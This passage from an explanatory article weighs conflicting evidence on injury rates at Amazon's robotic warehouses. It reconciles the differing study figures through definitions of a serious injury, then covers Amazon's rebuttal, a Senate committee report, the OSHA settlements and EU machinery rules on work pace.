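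The likely explanation is that robots take over long walks and heavy lifting, while people repeat a smaller set of movements faster. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses described the work as less exhausting, but some reported having to pick two to three times as many items. These posts are weaker evidence than the injury records because they come only from workers who chose to write them. The increase in minor injuries was sharpest around Prime Day and the winter holidays, which supports the idea that pace matters.

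Other investigations seem to contradict the fall in severe injuries. Engadget reported that Reveal, a US investigative newsroom, found a serious injury rate 50 percent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its non-robotic ones from 2016 to 2019. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a union coalition's figure of 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic warehouses in 2019, more than 54 percent above the rate at non-robotic sites.

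Much of the disagreement may come from different definitions of a serious injury. Reveal and the coalition counted an injury as serious if it led to time off or restricted work, so they included many injuries that Burtch and colleagues would call non-severe. If a fifth of the injuries at traditional sites were severe, a 40 percent fall in severe injuries and a 77 percent rise in non-severe ones would raise the total by about 54 percent, close to the coalition's figure. If half were severe, the total would rise by less than 20 percent. The total rises in both cases, so the studies are compatible.

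Amazon disputes that its robots make work more dangerous, and says that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates than its other sites of both recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost working time. Supply Chain Dive reported that the company had earlier attributed its high injury rates to unusually thorough reporting. Thorough reporting could explain a gap between Amazon and other employers, but not one between two groups of Amazon warehouses with the same reporting policy. The 2022 figures come from a later period than the studies, so conditions may have improved. But Amazon's comparison, like Reveal's, is between different kinds of building, and a site that handles small items would have fewer lifting injuries even without robots.

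US authorities have focused more on work pace and posture than on collisions. In December 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's labour committee reported that Amazon had found a link between work speed and injuries in its own studies, and had rejected some of the proposed remedies. Amazon called the report misleading. That month, the company also settled several OSHA cases over ergonomic hazards and agreed to company-wide measures.

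Protective stops cannot prevent this kind of harm, because no single movement is dangerous. Rotating tasks and lowering pick targets would address it more directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation directs designers to avoid work rates set by the machine and monitoring that requires long concentration. These rules apply to the machine's design, but the warehouse operator usually sets the pick target.
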